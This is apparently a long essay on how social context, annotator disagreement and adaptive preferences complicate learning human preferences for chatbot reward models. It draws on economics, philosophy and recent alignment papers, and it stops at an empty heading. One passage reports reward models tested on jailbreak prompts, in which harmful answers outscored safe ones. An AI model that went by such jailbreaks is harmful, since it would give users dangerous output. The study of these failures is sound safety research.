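People from different groups sometimes judge the same text differently. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. They also report that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgements of toxicity, but demographic traits explain little about how people judge less socially charged questions, such as whether two words have similar meanings.

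Apparent group differences can come from a few individuals. If three of the five women in a small sample are harsh about everything, an analysis that ignores each person's general harshness may report a difference between women and men. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) accounted for individual harshness in four large datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language. In two of them, no characteristic such as age, gender or education reliably predicted ratings by itself. An earlier study of one of these datasets found demographic differences, and Maurer and colleagues think this may be because it did not account for individual harshness.

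Combinations of characteristics mattered more. Hateful words raised offensiveness ratings more among older annotators than among younger ones. In another dataset, older people gave lower ratings than younger people among the very conservative, but higher ratings among the very liberal. An analysis of age alone would average these opposite patterns and show very little effect. In a third dataset, people's ratings of comments varied with how much moral importance they placed on protecting others from harm.

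Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators in that third dataset into two halves with similar backgrounds, and only about half of the patterns appeared in both. They designed their method to leave out small or uncertain effects, so a missing pattern may have been too weak to detect. In a fourth dataset, the best predictors of an annotator's toxicity rating were whether she was happy to see the comment and whether she thought it should be removed. Both are nearly the same judgement as the rating itself, so they explain little about why people differ.

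Re³Culture also shows large differences within cultures. On a survey of basic values, demographic groups within the same culture differed by 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.35 between cultures. A developer that hired only young city-dwellers as raters in Japan could therefore misrepresent Japan almost as badly as one that hired people from another country.

Reclaimed slurs are a hard case for the idea that members of a group can speak for it. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge social media posts containing a slur for gay people, Black people or women. Each judged posts containing a slur that targets their own community. Average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.15 for the slur for gay people, 0.06 for the one for Black people and 0.21 for the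 one for women.

Some of this disagreement came from missing context. One reader took a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Interviews suggested that annotators' personal histories with the words also mattered. The researchers recruited a small sample through organisations for people working in AI, so the exact figures may not apply to the wider communities. Alpha can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer to nearly every question. But with so little agreement, a developer that hires six members of a community and takes the majority view could easily get a different result by hiring a different six.

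This is a problem for two of Coyne's functions. A panel that matches the population in age, sex and ethnicity can still misrepresent the population's views, because people with the same characteristics disagree. This disagreement also limits how well models can predict ratings from demographic data. Random selection from the whole population avoids relying on these characteristics, if the sample is large enough and most of the people selected agree to take part.

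### The same person in a different setting

Chance and colleagues also asked each annotator to judge every post twice, supposing first that its author belonged to the targeted group and then that the author did not. Only the supposed relationship between author and target changed between the two judgments. Annotators were generally less willing to report a post as hate speech when they supposed that a member of the group had written it, except for the slur for women.

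A system given only the words of a post can't adjust for who wrote them. The researchers compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective, an automated tool for detecting abusive comments. For the slur for Black people, the tool's score differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 0.14 when they supposed an outsider had written it, but by 0.42 when they supposed the author was Black. The tool therefore scored Black users' posts roughly as the annotators would have judged the same words from outsiders.

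Ratings also depend on whom the annotator is answering for. Participants in Re³Culture completed the tasks once from their own perspective and once from what they took to be their community's. The two sets of values were similar but not the same. Answers given for the community may record a shared misjudgement, as they would have among the Saudi husbands. If the instructions don't specify a perspective, each annotator has to choose one, and the developer can't tell from the data which one she chose.

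People may also answer differently because they know that a machine will learn from them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach an AI system better norms. In one, players of a bargaining game turned down more unfair offers when they thought they were training an AI, although each refusal cost them money. A developer that wants to know how people behave would count this as a distortion, but one that wants to know how people think a system should behave may learn more from players who know they are training it.

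### Training annotators to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately influenced people's answers. They told participants that a vehicle moving around a grid lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal, then asked them to compare short clips of it. Suppose one clip shows the vehicle picking up a coin on a detour, and the other shows it heading straight for the goal without arriving. People who compare the points earned during the clips should choose the detour, while people who compare how good the vehicle's moves were should choose the direct route. Many learning programs are built on the assumption that people add up the points, so they will give wrong results for anyone who judges the quality of the moves instead.

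The researchers tried to make people's answers follow each rule. Some participants saw the relevant number beside each clip, others learned to calculate it, and others got a differently worded question, while control groups got none of these. Showing the number and training people both moved answers towards the rule the researchers had chosen. Rewording the question worked only in some cases. After training on one game, people judged clips from another. The habit of adding up points carried over, but the more demanding rule did not, perhaps because learning it had tired people out.

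The participants' answers changed even though they had all learned the same scoring system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see such influence as a way to improve training data, and the programs often did learn the game's rewards better from the influenced answers. The researchers could check this against the game's true scoring system. No such check exists for whether a chatbot's reply is helpful or tactful. If annotators' ratings fit the developer's model better after the annotators are trained, the ratings may have become clearer or merely more alike.

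The results don't carry over directly to chatbots, because the two rules usually give the same answer when people judge a single reply. But chatbot developers also influence annotators' answers when they provide guidelines and worked examples, or select annotators who agree with the researchers. This is appropriate if the annotators' job is to apply the designers' wishes, but presenting the resulting agreement as evidence that the public shares those wishes would be misleading.

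### Tired and distressed annotators

Annotators' working conditions could unintentionally influence their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged strain changes which replies annotators prefer. They suggest that people who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide may start to favour replies that validate the user's feelings immediately and put off giving advice.

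In their model, the effect of strain, like that of other shared pressures, does not average out. Suppose strain affects 20% of comparisons and raises the chance of choosing the validating reply by 15 percentage points in those comparisons. That reply's overall share then rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a score advantage of only 0.12. The next stage of training can enlarge the effect, because it multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(score advantage / strength of the drift penalty). With a penalty strength of 0.1, the chatbot's odds of giving the validating reply over the other would be multiplied by about 3.3.

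Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and upsetting material may also become distressed together. If 1,000 annotators work in teams of 200 and the correlation between teammates' answers is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent people. The correlation makes the average bias harder to measure, but not larger.

So far this is a hypothesis. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from people who compare chatbot replies. They predict that an annotator's liking for validation should grow with her exposure to distressing material, and that the resulting chatbot should become more validating mainly when users are upset. If it becomes equally warm when users ask about tax forms, they say, a general preference for friendliness is a better explanation. Only developers have the records needed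 to test the prediction about exposure.

### Testing the influence of an audience

Some of these studies changed the supposed author of a text, the perspective an annotator was asked to take, or what people believed their answers were for. None changed who would see the annotator's choices, or reminded her of one of her own roles before she compared chatbot replies. The studies therefore do not show how much the data is affected when a manager is watching, or when an annotator who is a nurse thinks of herself as one.

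A developer could test fairly cheaply whether being watched changes annotators' ratings by choosing at random which annotators a manager watches and telling those annotators they are being watched. It would need about 1,500 independent comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support for a frank answer from 60% to 55%. It could also test whether ratings depend on the role annotators answer in, by choosing at random which nurses answer as professionals and which answer as parents.

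Each annotator should also judge some of the same pairs again under unchanged conditions. If 20% of her choices change on this repeat, a similar rate of change after she learns that a manager is watching is not by itself evidence that being watched affects her choices. If the changes under observation mostly favour the cautious answer, while those under unchanged conditions go equally in both directions, being watched is the likely cause.

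## Whether a richer utility function can absorb the social part

A standard reward model has no information about whether a manager was watching an annotator, whether a nurse was answering as a nurse, or what everyone else in town had chosen. The case against such models has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A reward model gives an answer one score for a given prompt.
2. A person's comparison of two answers also varies with the audience, the reference group and the person's role.
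3. Some of this variation belongs to the preference and is not error.
4. Training data come from particular audiences, reference groups and roles, which the data do not record.
5. The score can therefore mislead when these conditions change.

### Testing the premises

Reward models give a single score by design, but a prompt can supply some of the context. If a user writes that she is a nurse on a children's ward, a reward model can score a list of warning signs higher than it would for a worried parent. The first premise is therefore a problem only for conditions that prompts leave out, such as who else is reading, which people seldom mention.

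The evidence that social conditions change comparisons is uneven. Party labels and visible audiences have changed people's choices in several experiments, while brief reminders of a role have had mixed results. For chatbot answers, the clearest evidence concerns raters' instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on the helpfulness comparisons predicted 72.6% of new helpfulness choices, while one trained on the harmlessness comparisons predicted 49.5% of them, no better than chance. The two halves also contain different kinds of conversation, which may explain part of the gap.

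The third premise is the most contested, but one good example is enough to establish it. Ruth rules against her friend because she is a judge, and ignoring that role would not bring anyone closer to her real preference. An annotator who favours soothing answers after weeks of distressing work is more likely to be making an error. The conclusion would hold even if all the variation were error, because a systematic error also misleads when conditions change. The premise matters more for choosing a remedy, since developers should try to remove an error but model a preference.

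The fourth premise describes a habit that developers could change. They often know who made a comparison, when, and under which instructions, but they don't give this information to the reward model. Also, the conclusion is only that the score *can* mislead. The score will do little harm if the conditions stay the same or the social influence is weak.

### Stable tastes with more inputs

The strongest reply is that social conditions can be inputs to a utility function, so they don't threaten the use of one. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. In their theory, households value what they produce from market goods with their own time and skill, rather than the goods themselves.

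Someone who listens to a lot of music, for example, comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker say this is because she has become better at listening, not because her taste has changed. An hour of music now gives her more appreciation, so she spends more hours on it, although she values appreciation as much as before.

They explain fashion in a similar way. People want social distinction, and fashionable clothes help to produce it. A person's distinction is R = D + h, where D comes from her social environment and h from her own efforts. When her neighbours start to dress better, D falls, and she buys new clothes to make up for it, though her taste for distinction hasn't changed.

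The same move works for most of the cases that seemed troublesome. The teenager has always wanted to fit in, and this year that means wearing wide trousers. People in Easton and Weston have the same utility function, h + Jm, but different values of m. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), by Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, contains a modern version of the move. Their theory gives each person a fixed list of weights on the features of an answer and its context. They say that if these features don't capture a person's utility, the theorist can add more features and the theory still applies.

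Stigler and Becker's defence of utility theory is convincing, but it does little to help developers. As the critics said, if the audience is an input to people's utility, a reward model that leaves out the audience is missing a variable.

### What the reply predicts

A theorist who may add any input can fit any behaviour, just as one who may redescribe the options can. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and even call it "trivial", since it is only a call for economists to apply their usual logic as widely as possible. They ask readers to judge it by the predictions it produces.

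Some of these predictions are substantive. If fashion produces distinction, it should be strongest in goods that other people see and that wear out quickly. There should be fashions in clothes but not in car pistons, and more fashion in furniture than in houses.

The formula for distinction also links how a person responds to a pay rise with how she responds to her neighbours' spending. Suppose a woman spends a tenth of any extra income on distinction, so that a pay rise of £100 leads her to spend £10 more on clothes. If her neighbours' new clothes reduce her distinction by as much as £100 would buy, the formula implies that she will spend £90 more to regain most of it. A researcher could test the formula by checking whether the two amounts add up to £100.

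She might instead give up on fashion, as some Stanford students gave up their wristbands after the "geeks" started wearing them. A theorist who holds that tastes are stable could then say that clothes now produce less distinction. That may be true, but if the theorist adds this change only after seeing the behaviour, the theory didn't predict it. A richer utility function predicts new choices only if the theorist decides in advance which conditions matter and how they combine.

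### Comparisons that hide how tastes are connected

Even with the right inputs, the data may not determine the function. The reflection problem is one obstacle. Another is that people are usually asked to compare only two options at a time. In a 1960 example by the economist Gérard Debreu, commuters choose among a blue bus, a red bus from company A and a red bus from company B, and every pair of buses splits them evenly. A model with one score per bus gives all three the same score and predicts that a third of commuters will choose each, so two thirds will ride a red bus. But if commuters choose by colour first, only half will ride a red bus.

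The paired choices are the same in both cases. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difficulty is general for a standard model in which utilities follow a joint normal distribution. No number of paired comparisons can determine how strongly a liking for one option goes with a liking for another, but choices of the best of three options can. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at least four answers at a time. Those rankings contain this information, but training on separate pairs discards it.

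Knowing which preferences go together would improve predictions about each user, but it wouldn't explain why those preferences go together. People who like one informal answer may like another because they share a taste for informality, or because they were all chatting with friends when they chose.

### What people want and how they act on it

Even if a learner could observe a person in every possible setting, it could not determine her preferences from her actions alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an account of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into action and includes all her biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the actions, and any reward function fits them when paired with a suitable planner.

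Suppose Nadia always picks the frank answer when she is alone and the cautious one when her manager is watching. At least four accounts fit every choice she makes:

| What Nadia wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Frank answers | Well when alone, but she gives in to pressure when watched |
| Answers that suit the company she is in | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit, whatever she wants |
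| Cautious answers when alone and frank ones when watched | She always does the opposite of what she wants |

All four accounts predict the same click in every setting, so more clicks cannot show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem either. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Very little extra code turns any account into its opposite, in which the person's wants are reversed and she pursues the reverse of what she wants. The account with a fixed habit is among the simplest, because it requires little more than a description of what Nadia does.

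The accounts that people would find reasonable probably need longer programs, because they have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with examples but do not prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which any account they chose had the shortest program.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, which observation alone cannot supply. People must already share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Most people would probably assume that Nadia's fear of a manager distorts her choices, but they might not see a distortion if she softened her words for a grieving friend. A developer could build a list of known biases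 into the model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a list will leave out undiscovered biases.

Asking Nadia is still worthwhile, but her answer is one more piece of behaviour, so it helps only if we assume that people usually report what they want.

This result doesn't affect how well a system can predict Nadia's choices. It matters when the system has to act for her, for instance by drafting a letter that her manager may read. If the developer makes no assumptions, then whatever the system does, its shortfall from the best outcome will be at least half the worst possible shortfall under some reward function that fits Nadia's behaviour. The result also explains why data can't settle the third premise of the case against reward models, since somebody has to make a judgement about Nadia to separate her preferences from her errors.

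### Pooled comparisons as a vote

When developers ignore the missing conditions and pool all the comparisons, the reward model still produces one score per answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing, on what day, or by which criterion. They prove that the scores from a Bradley–Terry model rank options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average chance that people choose it over another option picked at random.

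The winner need not be the option with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrate this with three options, and their numbers could describe three toasts for a party. Toast A is a private joke, B is short and sincere, and C is a standard formula. How good each toast is depends on who will be listening, which nobody records:

| | A (joke) | B (sincere) | C (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
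| Among friends (60% of comparisons) | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Among colleagues (30%) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Among strangers (10%) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Share of its comparisons that the toast wins | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A beats both B and C 60 to 40 and has by far the highest average utility. But B wins the Borda count, because it beats C 90 to 10. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair puts B about 0.15 points ahead of A and predicts that 54% of people would choose B over A, when 60% choose A. If the developer had left out C, the model would have put A first.

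Comparisons show which option people prefer but not by how much, so no method can always recover the average value from them. In another of the paper's examples, option A is always worth 0. Option B is worth either 3 or −1, with equal chances, so its average is 1. If B is instead worth either 1 or −3, its average is −1. In both cases exactly half the comparisons favour B, so the data can't show whether B is better or worse than A on average.

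The ranking matches average utility when the hidden context acts like random error, shifting each option's utility independently and by the same range of amounts. Developers assume something close to this about annotators. Social conditions usually don't act this way, because they affect some options more than others. For example, an audience of strangers lowers the utility of a private joke more than that of a standard formula.

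The proof assumes unlimited data and equal numbers of every comparison, so real reward models will follow the Borda count only roughly. The Borda count is not always worse than the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it gives less weight to extreme preferences, which can hurt a minority with a great deal at stake but can also protect everyone else from fanatics. But it gives people a reason to lie, because someone whose favourite is B can help B by ranking its main rival, A, below C.

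### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the simpler version, it learns an average and a spread. Training adjusts both to make the choices people made more probable under the model. As a result, answers that people judge inconsistently end up with a wide spread.

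The method detected the change of criterion in Anthropic's data without any information about it. The answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained this version on the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77% when they used the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 53% when they combined the two.

They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The researchers reduced this to 13.4% by using the better version of their method and judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. Accuracy in predicting which answers people found more helpful fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

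This kind of caution suits dangerous requests better than toasts. The standard formula has a lowest score of 2, compared with 0 and 1 for the other two toasts, so a cautious system would always recommend it even though it has the lowest average. A distributional model can show that a preference is conditional, like the teenager's, but not what it depends on. It can show that the joke sometimes fails, but not that it's a good choice for a user who is among friends.

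### A hidden variable for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds a hidden variable to the reward model to adapt it to a particular user. One network estimates the variable from several comparisons by the same person, and a second network uses that estimate to score answers. The only thing developers need to know about the person is which comparisons are hers.

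Suppose half of users like detailed answers and choose them 80% of the time, while the other half like short answers and choose detailed ones only 20% of the time. After a user chooses the detailed answer three times, the odds that she belongs to the first half are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. Poddar and colleagues report that their models outperformed existing methods by 10–25% on language datasets with conflicting preferences. Their method can also select the next comparisons to show a user, so it needs fewer.

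The hidden variable can represent a lasting taste, such as the grandson's liking for curry. It can also represent a mother's concern for her daughter, if the options mention the daughter. It does worse with conditional preferences. If the user made all three choices on a day when her teacher was watching, the model's 98% confidence in its conclusion about her rests on facts about the teacher. The model will still apply that conclusion in the evening, when she is alone and wants a short answer.

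A developer could reduce this problem by giving Ruth one variable for the comparisons she makes as a judge and another for the ones she makes as a friend. The mathematics would be the same, but somebody would have to record her role for each comparison.

### Value systems for groups

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) models a society as groups of people who weigh the same values differently. Everyone in the model shares an understanding of how far each option serves each value. The method learns this shared understanding and each group's weights from people's comparisons, and it assigns every person to one group. It looks for groups that represent their members' choices well and differ clearly from one another.

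Suppose a fast train scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for economy, and a slow one scores 0.4 and 0.8. A group that weights speed at 0.8 and economy at 0.2 rates the fast train at 0.76 and the slow one at 0.48. A second group, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, rates them at 0.41 and 0.68. Both groups accept the same scores for speed and economy, so they rank the trains differently only because their weights differ.

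Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to real data on train journeys and examined whether the learned value systems reflected people's purposes, such as business or shopping. But a person's purpose can change from trip to trip. Someone may travel on business on Monday and go shopping on Saturday, and a model that puts them in one group will get one of the journeys wrong.

The shared layer partly accounts for preferences that depend on a practice, because it lets a model learn what counts as respectful in a society before estimating how much each person cares about respect. It can't represent two communities that mean different things by "respectful", since the model assumes that they agree. It also doesn't capture preferences that a group holds as a group, because the method finds people with similar rankings, who may never have met, whereas the tennis partners share a plan.

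### Utilities that include other people's utilities

Economists also write models in which one person's utility depends directly on another's. If a mother and daughter care about each other, their utilities are

u(mother) = v(mother) + a × u(daughter)

u(daughter) = v(daughter) + b × u(mother)

where v is each person's own comfort, and a and b measure how much they care. The definitions are recursive, since each utility appears in the other. Solving them gives the mother a utility of (v(mother) + a × v(daughter)) / (1 − ab). The product ab has to be below 1, because otherwise each person's happiness would raise the other's without limit. A negative a could represent envy.

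Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and the last seat on a bus is worth 3 to the mother and 8 to the daughter. The mother gets a utility of 4 from sitting down and 5.3 from giving up the seat, so she stands. This kind of utility function is the natural way to represent a preference directed at another person, and a learner that used it would no longer conclude that the mother likes standing.

Her choices about seats don't distinguish this model from a simpler one in which she cares only about her daughter's comfort, with the same weight of 0.5. Dividing by (1 − ab) multiplies all her utilities by the same number and leaves their order unchanged, so she would give up the same seats under either model. To tell the models apart, a learner would need to see choices that affect a third person. If the daughter loves a friend, a mother who cares about her daughter's happiness has a reason to help the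 friend too, while one who cares only about her daughter's comfort does not. But helping the friend would not settle the question, because the mother may simply like the friend.

Mutual concern doesn't solve Hi-Lo, however, so these utilities can't represent a preference that belongs to a group. They also don't suit the teenager, who may want the same trousers as his classmates without caring about their happiness. Brock and Durlauf's model of conformity represents him better.

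### Predicting preferences from demographics

Many developers already know, or could ask for, their annotators' age, gender, race and education. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can use this information to predict how someone will judge a text. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had made 147,297 judgements of how polite, offensive, intimate, safe or positive texts were. They then trained Llama 3 to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the person's demographics, or the text plus a number identifying the person.

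Demographics improved the model's predictions when the training data included other ratings by the same people. But each person's identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number didn't help substantially. For people who weren't in the training data, demographics gave a negligible advantage over the text alone. If the model had learned how older women, for example, judge politeness, demographics should have improved its predictions for new older women.

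Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics helped mainly with people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her description identifies her, and the model learns her habits rather than those of a group. The version of Llama 3 they used was small, and a stronger model might find subtler patterns. However, the result fits other evidence that people with the same background often disagree.

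At best, predicting preferences from demographics captures tastes people acquired from an upbringing shared with others in the same category. It leaves out who is watching a person, what her friends are choosing, and which role she is in at the moment.

### How a convention turns into a trait

Group profiles that predict well carry a different risk. In data from a single year, everyone who lives in Easton is also surrounded by people who choose A. If the developer records only the town, the profile will represent the majority's current choice of A as a liking for A among people in Easton.

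A system that acts on the profile can then help make it true. Suppose a shopping assistant promotes A in Easton strongly enough to raise A's share from 47.5% to 62% if people ignored each other. Conformity amplifies the effect, and A's actual share rises from 92% to about 96%, so the next round of data will seem to confirm the profile. The promotion also removes the town's other stable outcome, in which nearly everyone chooses B. Without the promotion, a shortage that cut A's share to 50% would have led to that outcome. Now, even if the entire town switched to B, it would drift back to A within two years.

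*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) raises a similar worry about whole societies. If researchers had built AI in 1956 and aligned it with the values of the time, people today would find it repressive, and its wide use would have held back moral change. Freedman proposes learning a small number of scoring functions that everyone shares and describing each person by a set of weights on them. The system then chooses its answer by a vote among the resulting personal reward models. As values change, developers recruit new participants and fit only their weights, which earlier research suggests may take as few as ten comparisons each. Somebody still has to choose the voting rule, and Wojtowicz and colleagues stress that individual data do not settle that choice.

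Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, so there is limited evidence that it would track real moral change. New weights would keep Easton's profile up to date, but the profile would still treat this year's convention as something each resident values. New weights also can't represent a concern that is missing from the shared scoring functions. To separate residents' own values from the convention, a developer would have to record the date of each choice and what the person believed her neighbours were choosing.

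## Whether preferences shaped by others should be satisfied

A developer could know what a woman prefers in different roles and around different people, and still have to decide whether to help her get it. Many economists treat this question as settled, because they measure how well off people are by how far they get what they want. Critics reply that some preferences lack authority, meaning that because of how a person came to want something, her wanting it may give others little reason to provide it.

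### The fox and the grapes

*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, challenges theories that judge a society by whether people's wants are satisfied. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If the fox no longer wants grapes, such a theory gives no reason to object to keeping them from him. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has changed to fit what his circumstances allow.

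Elster objected to only some of the ways people adjust to limits. A Stoic chooses to train himself to want little, whereas the fox stops wanting the grapes without noticing the change. People's preferences also change as they learn from experience, as when someone tries both city and country life and settles on the city. To tell learning from adaptation, Elster asked what happens when the lost option returns. If the fox wants the grapes as soon as somebody brings a ladder, his indifference came from being unable to reach them. But passing this test doesn't prove that a preference is sound, since someone who has gone without something for a lifetime may not want it even when it becomes available.

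In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described meeting women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had been badly malnourished and had lacked reliable clean water. They had felt no anger about this and had not thought their conditions unhealthy, because they knew no others. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Nussbaum also described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln for less pay than the men, with no chance of promotion, and accepted this as something she could not change.

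Amartya Sen found a similar pattern in a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen did not believe the widows were so much healthier. A program that learned from these answers how to allocate medicine would have favored the widowers.

Nussbaum concluded that governments should guarantee everyone certain capabilities, such as being able to eat well and take part in politics, whether or not people complain of lacking them. A capability is a real opportunity that people are free not to use, so a person with plenty of food can still fast.

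### People who have adapted can still judge

Suppose a mother gives her sons the best food and eats what is left. She may believe that women deserve less, or she may not know that she is anaemic. Or she may have worked out that her sons will support her in old age and that her husband will hit her if she takes more. In that last case she understands her situation, and an outsider would be mistaken to lecture her on her self-worth.

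In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader warns that deciding a woman with adapted preferences can't think for herself gives outsiders an excuse to overrule her. People rarely adapt in every part of their lives, and a woman who accepts smaller meals may fight hard for her daughter's schooling. Khader therefore looks at what the preference does to the woman's life. It is suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, the woman formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she would probably give it up after thinking it over in better ones.

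Khader treats a suspect preference as a reason to find out more from the person who has it. A chatbot could act in the same spirit. If Jayamma asked it how to carry bricks with less back pain, it should tell her, because refusing to help until she wanted a better job would leave her in the same job and still in pain. It could also tell her that Indian law requires equal pay for equal work.

### Filtering out other people

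Estimating how much other people contributed to a preference and subtracting it can remove current social pressure, but not influence that has already changed a person's private taste. In Brock and Durlauf's model of conformity, this would mean keeping the private taste h and discarding the social pull Jm. It would work in Easton if somebody could measure the two parts. It would not have helped the widows near Calcutta, who may have felt no pressure on the day of the survey because a lifetime of being told to expect little had altered h itself.

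The filter would therefore have to account for a person's upbringing. Philosophers who write about relational autonomy deny that this would reveal a self that other people had not shaped. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects several versions of this view. People learn from others the language they think in, the habit of weighing reasons and the confidence to act on their own conclusions, so their capacity to run their own lives depends on relationships too.

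Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She doesn't realise that she would rather paint until a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. Filtering out her parents' influence removes her preference for law, and filtering out her colleague's as well removes her preference for painting. Both influences are social, but most people would keep the colleague's question and discard the parents' pressure, so the filter needs a standard for telling good influence from bad.

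### Three standards and where they disagree

Philosophers have proposed several standards. Three of the main ones give different verdicts on these cases:

| | Does she endorse it on reflection? | Did she form it under fair conditions? | Did she form it without being manipulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A villager who doesn't mind having no clean water | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Brown's lawyer, who wants to please her parents | No | Yes | Yes |
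| A patient who wants a useless pill after a fake doctor recommends it | Only until she learns of the fraud | Yes | No |

Harry Frankfurt developed the best-known version of the first standard, on which a desire is a person's own if she wants to be moved by it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), John Christman also considers the desire's history, asking whether she would feel alienated from it if she reflected on how she came to have it. If she would not, the desire can still be her own even though others gave it to her.

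Stoljar objects that reflection can miss the worst cases, because people judge their desires by values they learned in the same place. She discusses women whom the sociologist Kristin Luker interviewed in California in the 1970s. They had risked unwanted pregnancies partly because using contraception would have meant admitting that they planned to have sex, which they thought improper for a woman. Luker saw them as weighing advantages and disadvantages. Stoljar replies that the norm behind one of those disadvantages was false and oppressive, and that a woman who has absorbed it is not fully autonomous, however carefully she reasons.

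Christman resists putting such conditions on what an autonomous person may want. A nun may sincerely embrace a life of obedience, and denying her autonomy gives others grounds to ignore her in public debate. This seems right about her standing as a citizen, but it does not show that her preference is good for her. In practice, a government can treat these questions separately, for example by counting a woman's vote in full and also piping clean water to her village before she asks for it.

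Requiring preferences to form under fair conditions rules out the villager's preference, but as a strict test it also rules out legitimate ones. Nelson Mandela's wish for a democratic South Africa formed under grossly unfair conditions, and that did not make it less authoritative. The standard is more useful as a reason to ask whether the unfairness explains the preference, and whether the person would keep the preference if the unfairness ended.

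The ban on manipulation requires the fewest assumptions about how people should live, so it may be the easiest for developers to adopt. It does little for the villagers, however, because their preferences could have formed without anyone tricking them. Developers would also have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary teaching, which can shape preferences without argument, as when parents teach a two-year-old that hitting is wrong.

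These standards give reasons to respond differently to different preferences, but none of them can be used simply to keep some preferences and discard the rest. A system can warn the patient about the fake doctor, ask the lawyer what she would do if her parents had no view, and tell the villager about cheap ways to treat water.

### What people would want if they were wiser

A more ambitious idea is to satisfy the preferences people would have after improving them. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

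The last condition makes the extrapolation social, so its result can depend on who reflects together. Suppose the people of Easton and Weston reflect for years without changing their private tastes or their wish to agree with those around them. If each town reflects separately, Easton keeps its large majority for option A and Weston keeps its large majority for B. If everyone reflects alone, B wins narrowly. If the towns are equal in size and reflect together, they start with 49% for A, below the threshold needed to sustain it, and end with 94% for B. Better reasoning might weaken conformity, but the programmer would still have to decide who reflects with whom.

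Some values, such as malevolence and ideological fanaticism, may also survive any amount of reflection, as Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. A fanatic may regard giving up his beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and so use a powerful AI to make the world fit them. One contributor to *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* is more hopeful, arguing that human brains are very similar, that people's moral views have already converged a good deal, and that those who still disagree can bargain. Many wishes also concern a person's own life, so people can often satisfy them without conflict.

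Past convergence is weak evidence about whether reflection would make moral views converge, since conquest and trade can spread a moral view as well as argument can. The point about bargaining is stronger because it doesn't require moral agreement, though it does require fanatics to compromise, and they are the least likely to do so.

### Moral values as moves in a status game

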